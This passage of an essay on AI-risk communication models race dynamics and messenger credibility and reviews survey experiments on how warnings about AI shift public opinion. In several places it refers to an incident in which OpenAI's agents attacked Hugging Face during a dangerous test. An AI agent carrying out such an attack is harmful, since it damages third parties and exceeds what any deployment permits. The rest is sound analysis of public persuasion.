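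More information can also reduce the risk. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the same formulas give a 56% chance of disaster when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability takes risks in case the rival is only slightly better, but it stops taking them if it can see that it is too far behind to win. When capabilities are public, teams take the greatest risks if they learn that they are nearly level.

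Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the original model, in which the state with the higher score always wins. In their version, a number called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage matters. A state that is 0.1 ahead on score wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99% of the time when it is 50. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to bring victory. It also affects whether secrecy or openness is more dangerous. In one of their worked examples, secrecy is more dangerous when decisiveness is below about 6, and openness is more dangerous above that.

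Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but the United States still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Sputnik had a similar effect without any bluff. Its launch showed that the Soviet Union was narrowly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite project that had been running late. The researchers chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases don't test it.

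They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk by persuading competitors that cutting corners is worthwhile. Their example was the excitement over large language models when the experts they cited thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has weakened that example, but the reasoning still applies to campaigners. Someone who tells the public that whoever is first by a month will rule the world is also telling competitors that the race is highly decisive. A campaigner can explain that companies are cutting corners to compete without saying that two of them are nearly level.

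The same formula gives a rough measure of an attention hazard. Suppose a warning halves enmity from 1 to 0.5 but also inspires a capable newcomer, who cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1. Safety then falls from 0.3 to 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2. The warning improves safety only if the lead stays above 0.15. A newcomer far behind changes nothing, because the leader worries only about its closest rival, but more teams make a close rival more likely. With enmity of 1, capabilities between 0 and 1 and all information public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

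That average assumes newcomers are typically as capable as existing teams. This was more plausible when OpenAI started than in late 2026, when few new companies could raise enough money to compete. Governments could, so the hazard now probably comes mostly from frightened officials, as Karnofsky feared. A government's hostility matters as well as its ability. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

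The original model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. But a company that is losing the race can also run dangerous tests, like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for disasters caused by losers, they find that states take even less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

### How a rational listener treats a flawed messenger

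Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and then an excitable campaigner warns her about it. She knows that he warns 90% of the time when a danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. Out of 1,000 such dangers, the 100 real ones would lead to 90 warnings and the other 900 would lead to 270. Since 90 of the 360 warnings would be correct, hearing one should raise her belief from 10% to 25%.

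If he warned about everything, 100 of his 1,000 warnings would be correct. Her belief would stay at 10%, no matter how passionate he was, and even if this warning was correct.

How much a warning should raise a listener's belief therefore depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is three for the excitable campaigner. A cautious scientist who warns about 60% of real dangers and 5% of imaginary ones misses many more real dangers than he does, but her ratio is twelve, so her warning would raise the listener's belief from 10% to 57%. The complaints that scientists are too slow to raise the alarm and that campaigners raise it too readily may both be right.

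Faults in a messenger matter to this listener only if they affect the ratio. A company that would call its models frighteningly powerful whether or not they were has a ratio of one, so she should ignore that claim. An employee who resigns and then warns, as Jacob Coxon did, deserves more attention, because few people give up a good job over a danger they don't believe in. Rudeness, odd clothes and unpopular friends shouldn't count unless people with those traits also raise more false alarms.

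Repeated warnings add evidence only to the extent that the speakers are independent. If a second campaigner with the same ratio reached his conclusion separately, hearing both should raise the listener's belief to 50%. If he merely repeats the first, it should stay at 25%. The small circle of AI safety experts falls between these two cases.

An uninformative messenger can't make this listener less worried, because she ignores him. To lower her belief in the danger, he would have to warn more often when there was no danger than when there was, as a company might if it talked about extinction only when its products were disappointing. But a weak case could also lower her belief if she assumes that the campaign sent its best speaker and so has no stronger case to make. That assumption is reasonable if somebody chose the speaker to represent everyone else, but much less so in a debate that anybody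 can join.

The calculation leaves out most of what makes persuasion difficult. Real listeners don't know any speaker's rate of false alarms, so they guess from tone, politics and what their friends think. Only experiments can show how closely they follow the rule. The calculation also assumes everyone is already listening, but a shocking speaker may reach many people who would never have listened to the careful scientist.

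### What a failed warning costs

The listener doesn't know these rates, so she has to judge a source by its record. Her trust is the probability she gives to the source being well informed. Suppose it starts at 50%, and that 20% of warnings from well-informed sources fail, compared with 60% from uninformed ones. A failed warning is then three times as likely to occur if the source is uninformed, so her trust falls from 50% to 25%. A second failure would take it to 10%.

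On these figures, success restores trust more slowly than failure reduces it. Informed sources are right 80% of the time and uninformed ones 40%, so a correct warning only doubles the odds that the source is informed. After one failure and one success her trust is 40%, and it takes a second success to bring it above 50%.

A failed warning can also weaken the next one. Suppose an informed source warns about 90% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones, while an uninformed source warns half the time whether or not the danger is real. A listener who starts with a 10% belief in the danger should move to about 21% after a warning if she thinks there is a 50% chance that the source is informed. If an earlier failure has cut that chance to 25%, she should move to only 14%, so the same warning raises her belief by less than half as much. If she thinks all AI campaigners rely on the same few experts,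 she will discount the other campaigners too, which is the credibility spillover that Leicht and MacAskill worry about.

The more confident a warning is, the more trust the speaker loses if it fails. Suppose two speakers each start with 50% trust, and assume for simplicity that the disasters uninformed people predict never happen. One says there is a 10% chance of disaster by a certain date, and the other says 95%. If the date passes without disaster, trust in the first speaker should fall only to about 47%, because an informed person who gave a 10% chance would see nothing happen nine times out of ten. Trust in the second should fall to about 5%. Stating a modest probability therefore helps protect the credibility of a campaigner who may need to speak again.

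Stating a probability protects a speaker's credibility only if people remember the number. If 2027 passes without disaster, a listener who remembers "10% by 2027" as "they said we'd all be dead by 2027" will distrust the careful speaker as much as the confident one. Besides honesty, careful speakers therefore have a practical reason to repeat their uncertainty.

The calculation also assumes that everybody can tell when a warning has failed. If a warning leads developers to take precautions and nothing bad happens, the warning may have worked but look like a false alarm. Partial disasters are just as hard to judge. Some people will think the Hugging Face attack vindicated years of warnings, while others will point out that nobody died.

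### When any of ten groups can speak

The analysis so far covers one messenger making one decision. In practice, dozens of campaigners, companies and researchers can each address the public without consulting the others. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this can go wrong even if every messenger means well.

Suppose a message would do more harm than good, and each of ten groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one sends the message. With twenty groups, the chance is 88%. The message can reach the public even if the average group is quite sensible, because only the most optimistic group has to send it.

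One historical example of an attention hazard dates from 1939, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared Germany was building a bomb, so he told colleagues and started Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

A group can protect itself by sharing its reasoning with the others before it acts. It can also ask why nobody else has sent such an obviously useful message, and treat their silence as evidence that it may have misjudged. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under some simple assumptions, each of four groups should act only if the benefit it expects is at least as large as the typical error in its estimate. If the ten groups voted instead, the chance of six or more wrongly approving the harmful message would be about one in 7,000.

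Requiring every organisation to agree before anyone speaks would be a poor rule, because the curse also works in reverse. One mistaken group could block a helpful warning. Suppose the ten groups are considering a joint statement that would help, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would do harm. If any group can veto the statement, there is a 65% chance that it never appears.

The 65% figure also assumes that the groups make mistakes independently, but in a field as small as AI safety, their errors probably overlap. If all ten thought exactly alike, the chance of a harmful message would be only 10%, but then a vote would offer no protection either. The calculation also counts every harmful message equally, even though a bad hour on national television might matter and a bad post that a few hundred people read may not matter at all.

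Bostrom and colleagues concede, as an objection to their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who defied their peers. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them and revealed how badly the war in Vietnam was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues' own answer to the objection is that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. They also suggest that a vote might include everyone a decision affects, not only those able to act.

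This last suggestion supports the case for publicity. The public is most affected by a decision about whether to warn it, and nobody can ask people whether they want to know about a danger without telling them about it. So the curse is a strong reason for campaigners to check a particular message with others before sending it, but a weak reason for a small circle of experts to keep the whole subject to itself.

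### A break-even calculation

The remaining disagreement is whether a clumsy warning today does enough good to justify making a better warning later less persuasive. In an invented example, a clumsy message reaches a million people, wins over 3% of them and repels 1%. That is 30,000 supporters and 10,000 opponents, a net gain of 20,000. Without it, a careful messenger would later have won 100,000 supporters. If the clumsy message cuts that number by 20%, the loss of 20,000 supporters cancels the earlier gain.

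The clumsy message repelled only 10,000 people. Even if the careful messenger would have won over all of them, that would account for only half of the fall. The rest must come from people the clumsy message did not repel, such as viewers of a hostile news report about it. Opponents of flawed messengers therefore need to show that the harm spills over beyond the people who disliked the message.

The careful messenger might also appear too late or never. Suppose she needs three years to find her audience, and each year there is some chance that the AI race is decided before she finishes. Assuming early supporters count from the first day, the table shows how large a fall in her following would cancel the gain from speaking now.

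| Yearly chance that the outcome is settled | She is certain to appear | She is 50% likely to appear |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 39% | 78% |
| 40% | 93% | No fall is large enough |

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years should therefore be much more tolerant of flawed messengers than people who expect it in twenty. Yudkowsky's supporters and Ó hÉigeartaigh might agree about how audiences behave but disagree about publicity because they have different views of how much time is left. A campaigner who exaggerates how little time is left also makes his own clumsiness look more excusable, so he is a poor judge of whether it should be excused.

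If half of the new supporters lose interest within a year while the people the message repelled stay hostile, the net gain falls from 20,000 to 5,000. A 5% fall in the careful messenger's following would then cancel the remaining 5,000, provided she is certain to arrive in time.

The calculation's most serious weakness is that it gives everyone equal weight. The wealthy donor whom MacAskill failed to interest would count as just one of the 10,000 opponents. The calculation also leaves out what the supporters go on to demand.

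### Two published ways to weigh reach against quality

In *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt considers a similar choice about how the effective altruism movement should grow. He places everybody on two scales. Awareness is how much a person knows about a movement, and inclination is how favourably they regard it, or would if they knew more. He uses "publicity" for work that raises awareness, such as a stunt that makes the news, and "advocacy" for work that reaches fewer people but improves their inclination.

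The better choice depends on how the movement ends up. If nearly everyone accepts the case once they hear it, or if the movement will run out of useful work, its final size is more or less fixed. Campaigners can only make it grow sooner, and publicity usually does that best. But if society will stay divided, as it has over abortion, the number of people who eventually join depends on people's inclination. Bad feeling might also make the movement collapse.

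In his example, a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will eventually reach a million. A controversial act would bring in 300 people at once but put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. The act looks worthwhile today, when that 1% is only 100 people, but it will be 10,000 people once the movement reaches full size. Over the next twenty years, the movement loses more than twice as much work as the act added.

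Gaining 300 members early brings the movement's growth forward by a month, which is worth about 81,000 person-years of work by Cotton-Barratt's method. Losing 10,000 members means losing 10,000 person-years every year, so the controversial act stays ahead until about eight years after the movement stops growing. A campaigner who expects the AI race to be over by then could accept all of Cotton-Barratt's figures and still choose controversy.

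He also assumes that a movement grows mostly because its members recruit others. He notes that if outside events cause the growth instead, an extra member today matters much less in the long run, while changes in how people feel could still be very important. Public concern about AI grows partly because of events like the Hugging Face attack, so under his model campaigners have less reason to hurry but just as much reason to avoid making enemies. In a foreword he added in 2017, he said he had overlooked the difficulty of coordinating a larger movement, which means that twice as many members may do much less than twice as much good.

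Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), a study with Austin Chen, took a more practical approach. They wanted donors to be able to compare video channels by how much good viewing each dollar bought, so they multiplied the minutes people spent watching by three weights:

- **Audience:** how much influence the viewers have. An average person counts as 1, and most channels should score between 1 and 10.
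- **Fidelity:** how well the message gets across and how important it is, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber.
- **Alignment:** how closely the message matches what the person using the scale wants viewers to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose a crude ten-minute video gets a million views, a careful one of the same length gets 100,000, and viewers watch a third of each. If the crude video has an audience weight of 2 and a fidelity of 0.1, the careful one has 4 and 0.5, and both get full marks for alignment, each scores about 670,000 quality-weighted minutes. The careful video's audience weight is twice as high and its fidelity five times as high, which offsets the crude video's tenfold advantage in views.

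Abramovitch found that good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar, while a dollar of YouTube advertising would buy about 8 unweighted minutes. The comparison somewhat favors the channels because only their figures are weighted, but it suggests that making good videos is a cheap way to reach people.

The individual scores are much less reliable. One creator complained that the study had underestimated the viewing time of his TikTok clips by a factor of ten, and his own corrections raised their score from 18 to 389. The argument continued in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the Effective Altruism Forum version. The creator rated the fidelity of his clips at 0.9, then halved this after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much. Abramovitch had given Miles a high audience weight partly because all of the roughly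 fifty people he asked named Miles first. He met most of them at social gatherings and acknowledged that this biased the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety.

Their scale counts every minute equally, although people probably learn more from their first minute on the subject than from their hundredth. It also leaves out the viewers a video drives away, which is a more serious omission for judging flawed messengers. Alignment can be negative, but only when the message is wrong. Abramovitch mentions that an audience weight could in theory be negative too, but suggests ignoring this. An abrasive speaker with an accurate message therefore always gets a positive score, and more viewers always raise it.

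Cotton-Barratt's model has the opposite strengths to Abramovitch and Chen's scale. It counts opponents and future supporters, but it ignores cost and assumes that everyone who knows about a movement understands it. Suppose a popular video explains the danger accurately but insults half its audience. On Abramovitch and Chen's scale, the video would be a good use of donors' money. Under Cotton-Barratt's model, it could be a serious mistake, depending on how many of the insulted viewers would otherwise have joined later. Neither method estimates that number, so anyone choosing between them for this purpose would need to measure it first.

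## Experiments on messages about AI risk

The break-even calculation assumed that a clumsy message wins over 3% of the people it reaches. That figure was invented, but several research teams have measured how warnings about AI change people's opinions. Opinions usually moved in the direction of the warning. There is much weaker evidence that people acted on the warning or still held their new opinions two months later.

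### Whether warnings change minds

The most reliable way to test a warning is to show it to a randomly chosen group of people and show nothing to the rest. The two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their later answers probably comes from the warning. Asking the same people before and after they read something is cheaper but less reliable, because they can often guess what the researcher hopes to find, and thinking about the subject for half an hour may itself change their answers.

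Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read either nothing or five headlines with their opening lines. The headlines were all about AI's existential threats, all about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or all about its benefits. To keep the prose similar across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times.

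People who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who had read nothing did. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 0.28 points higher in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest staying put. This is a small effect, but the participants read only five headlines. When the third experiment asked the same question on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. People can also think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting it to cause one.

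Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer texts. They mainly tested whether people think differently about AI when writers describe it as if it were human. Most of their 815 American participants read neutral articles, either with phrases about how models "think" or with those phrases edited out, and the wording made little or no difference. To check that reading could change minds in a single session, they also gave 97 participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

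Those 97 people came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and her co-authors report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, so it measures the strength of the evidence that opinions moved, but not how far they moved. The data were too weak to settle whether the packet made people more afraid of losing control of AI, a risk much closer to what campaigners want them to understand.

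The result for society is more reliable than the result for safety testing because people answered the same question before and after the reading. For safety testing, the researchers asked different questions afterwards, so part of the fall may come from the questions themselves. They also compared these 97 readers only with their own earlier answers, and dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test, which left people who had read more carefully than most people read the news.

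The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns for public awareness, ran some of the earliest tests. In April 2023 it questioned 350 Americans before and after they read or watched one of seven news items, with 50 people for each. Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose for every item, from 0.7 points for a Fox News video to 1.5 points for items from CNN and The Economist.

One of the seven was Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which had turned John Sherman into a campaigner and which MacAskill blamed for putting off a very rich donor. Its 50 readers raised their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 11 percentage points, the largest increase for any item. Another TIME article, on why uncontrollable AI looked more likely than ever, raised the average by about 4 points. Concern rose by 1.3 points after each article. So Yudkowsky's article persuaded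 ordinary readers, at least for a few minutes. With 50 readers per article, the difference between the 11-point and 4-point increases could easily be due to chance, and nobody asked whether his readers would now listen to a more moderate expert.

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people better. More than 80% of participants given an item from CNN, CNBC, TIME or The Economist had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. But the items also differed in speaker, length and subject. The Fox video, for example, was about the White House's response to concerns over AI. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show people the same words under different logos.

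These tests also made it easy for a message to look effective. Participants listed the events most likely to cause human extinction, saw a news item about the dangers of AI, and then answered the same question again, so AI was likely to move up the list.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, which benefits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. If the critics are right, people who read the headlines about existential threats should have been less worried about present harms than people who read nothing. The table shows how the headlines changed ratings of present harms. The last column gives the p-value after correction for multiple tests, and researchers usually treat a difference as real only if this value is below 0.05.

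| What people rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
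| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the critics predicted. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. This result narrowly missed statistical significance, and a critic could reasonably have cited it as support. But the effect did not appear again in the third experiment, where more people answered the same question. A calculation from that experiment's published figures shows that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

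Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, regardless of what they had read. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Perhaps they gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad, or perhaps many of them did not picture a catastrophe as something that could kill everyone. If the second explanation is right, people can hear campaigners warn that AI poses an existential risk without understanding that this would be far worse than harms such as biased hiring software.

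In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), Hoes says the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Her statement is more careful than the title of her article, and I would be wrong to read more into it.

The experiments measured what individuals worry about after reading a few headlines, and an individual can worry about two things at once. But newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have time for only a few bills, so talk of extinction could still displace discussion of present harms in both. Experiments on individual readers would not detect this.

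### A talk to an interested audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what a Harvard audience thought before and after a public talk by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At the event, on 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and another 13 answering questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

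For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

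People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

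All these groups started with similar estimates, so a high starting point doesn't explain why the experts' estimates held steady. More likely, the experts had heard the arguments before, and the rational listener described earlier would not raise her estimate again on hearing the same evidence twice. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have learned more from the counterarguments. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer at all, so the result gives weak support to a sceptic's claim that the people who knew most were the least impressed.

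This audience was not representative of the general public. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and their average estimate beforehand was already 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, which did not assume that companies would be unimpeded, gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

The study also had no control group, and Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The answers were anonymous, but people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may still favor his views. About 180 people attended, and roughly half are missing from the comparison, including 40 who answered only the first survey. If some left early because the talk bored or annoyed them, the published average overstates how persuasive it was.

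Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, and confidence rose most among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could also be a warning sign, because an hour with one persuasive speaker made newcomers more confident about a question on which experts disagree widely.

### Which messages people choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling.

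Messages about jobs scored best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at separating messages that people would all call "quite persuasive" if they rated them individually. But participants must pick a worst message each time they pick a best, so some theme has to come last even if every message works. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 12 readers in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would lead 10. The extinction message would lose most of the comparisons despite being nearly as effective, and it would also lose them if the numbers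 were 2 and 0. The test did not measure participants' beliefs before and after they read the messages, and participants did not have to sign anything.

Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real, lowered the score for the whole mental-health theme. Without it, people picked mental-health messages as best about as often as worst. Different wording might have raised the score for existential risk too, although Trippenbach and his co-authors found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its presentation.

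They offer three psychological explanations for the poor result. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence that these explanations apply to warnings about AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they say changed opinions about nuclear war. They argue that viewers could connect the film to Hiroshima and to the bombed cities of the Second World War.

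If that answer is right, the ranking could change as AI causes memorable disasters of its own. The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so messages about losing control of AI could not yet include such an example.

People's reactions to ordinary news about AI also seem to depend on what they imagine it being used for. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, randomly gave 1,491 Americans short reports about advances in language, medicine and dating that did or did not involve AI. People trusted the advances less when they involved AI, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. Everyone read about some advance, so the experiment can't show whether the news itself reduced trust.

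Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should first raise concern about jobs and children, then direct it towards safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophes. They admit that the effort could get no further than something like age limits for chatbots. Leicht expects popular movements to drift towards easier causes in this way, but these campaigners would start with one on purpose.

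### Why people can believe a warning and still not act

Warnings about extinction raised concern in one experiment and came last in another, but both results can be true because the experiments made different comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read a warning with people who read nothing, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared warnings with one another. A message can raise concern about extinction and still leave it below concern about jobs, especially if concern about extinction started much lower.

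Even concerned people won't act unless they think the action would help and is theirs to take. In focus groups that Trippenbach and his co-authors describe, participants cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the top-ranked theme might produce fewer petitions than its score suggests. With extinction, the difficulty may be that a petition seems absurdly small compared with the danger. Soares makes a similar point about mild bills, but none of these experiments varied the size of the remedy.

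Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured both opinions and willingness to act. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, or read no statement. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers.

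Among participants who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only around 3% did. The link came at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures, and the researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read.

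The balanced statement offers a rough test of Soares's claim that softened warnings do harm. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, less than the pessimistic statement did, and cut willingness to sign any petition by 3.5 points. Nearly all of that fall came from the petition in favour of AI, so the worried side lost almost no willing signers, and the fall is little evidence for Soares's claim. The balanced statement is also only a rough stand-in for a hedged warning about extinction, because it described AI's benefits and was about jobs.

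### Whether the effect lasts

Of these researchers, only Battiston and colleagues questioned the same people again weeks later. About two months after the experiment, 2,991 participants answered a second survey, and those who had read different statements no longer differed in how much they wanted politicians to intervene. By a rough calculation, a survey of that size would very probably have detected the effect if all of it had survived, but could easily have missed it if only half had. In the meantime, the United States had also elected a president and the German government had collapsed, which gave people many other things to think about.

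The other studies measured opinions within a single session or evening, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a campaign, in which people might hear a warning many times, or of a single article that most readers soon forget. In the break-even calculation, a clumsy message lost most of its value if support faded while the people it had repelled stayed hostile. None of these studies measured whether annoyance lasts longer than persuasion.

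Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) reports that a growing share of Americans mention AI when asked to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, which followed the incidents of summer 2026. The question doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't prompt people to give that answer.

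The Observatory warns that its method is rough and that 34% means little by itself. It recruited different people through an online panel each time, so nobody knows whether the same individuals stayed worried. It thinks that faster progress in AI and the summer's news coverage may explain the latest rise. That is a reasonable guess, but campaigners were also active throughout the period, and the surveys can't separate the effect of campaigning from the effect of events.

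### Messages about the race and about accountability

The usual warning makes three claims, about danger, competition and accountability. None of these studies tested whether people respond to them differently, and the texts they used were mostly about catastrophe or jobs. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding how to talk about the race, because the claim about accountability may be easier to believe than the claim about extinction, and much easier for a clumsy speaker to get right.

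Hou and colleagues came closest to testing the claim about accountability. They described harms involving AI and asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. After the Doomsday packet, the evidence moderately favoured no change in how much people blamed developers. Frightening people about AI may therefore not be enough to make them hold developers responsible. But one of the harms was a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, which is very different from two companies cutting corners to beat each other.

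A better experiment would randomly assign people to receive a message about the danger, the race, the lack of oversight, all three, or something unrelated. Researchers would then ask participants whether they wanted binding rules and whether they wanted their own country to build the technology first. The second question matters because a message about the race might mainly convince people that their side should win it, which is the attention hazard that worries Karnofsky.

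Such an experiment would be expensive. If about 43% of people say they would sign a petition, researchers need roughly 4,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. Five groups would take about 21,500 people, twice as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited across all three of their experiments. Questioning everyone again a few months later would require recruiting even more.

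## Experiments on flawed messengers

Most AI warnings that researchers have tested on the public, such as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, had no particular speaker. To find out how much a speaker's faults matter, an experimenter has to keep the words the same and change either the speaker or what the audience knows about the speaker. Those faults may lead people to think less of the speaker, doubt the warning, or lose trust in others who give a similar warning. These effects can occur separately, since a listener may consider a campaigner a hypocrite and still believe his warning.

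There is little research on flawed messengers who warn about AI, and what exists is recent. Much of the better evidence comes from studies of climate change, where scientists have long worried that speaking out would damage their reputations.

### Warnings from the heads of AI companies

In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, so researchers can follow their reactions from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, in late July and mid-August, in which conservative and liberal men and women listened to scripts that argued for AI safety rules.

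The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the three men with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and people no longer saw talk of catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

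The firm removed the executives and added the attack in the same rewrite, so its results can't show whether the executives were bad messengers. Conservatives may have distrusted them, or they may have wanted a real incident before believing anyone. In the August script, the firm also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising. Focus groups are small, and the firm gives no group sizes or scores. A fair comparison would need four scripts: one with only the executives, one with only the attack, one with both, and one with neither.

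Participants in the July round also supported six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies in the firm's recommended message include compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. This result should comfort campaigners because, in this case at least, conservatives backed particular accountability rules even though the executives failed to persuade them that AI could be catastrophic.

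Pollsters recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults in March and April for Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). They quoted Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. The warning made an impression on many people, but a majority did not trust him to manage it. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the thing he warned about. When asked about Musk's ownership of the chatbot Grok, people gave answers that depended more on their feelings about him than on the product.

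The poll was not an experiment, because no respondents heard the same warning from a different messenger, but it suggests that people can believe a warning while distrusting the person who gives it. That isn't necessarily bad for a campaign that wants outside oversight, since someone who thinks that AI is dangerous and that Musk can't manage it already has a reason to want that oversight.

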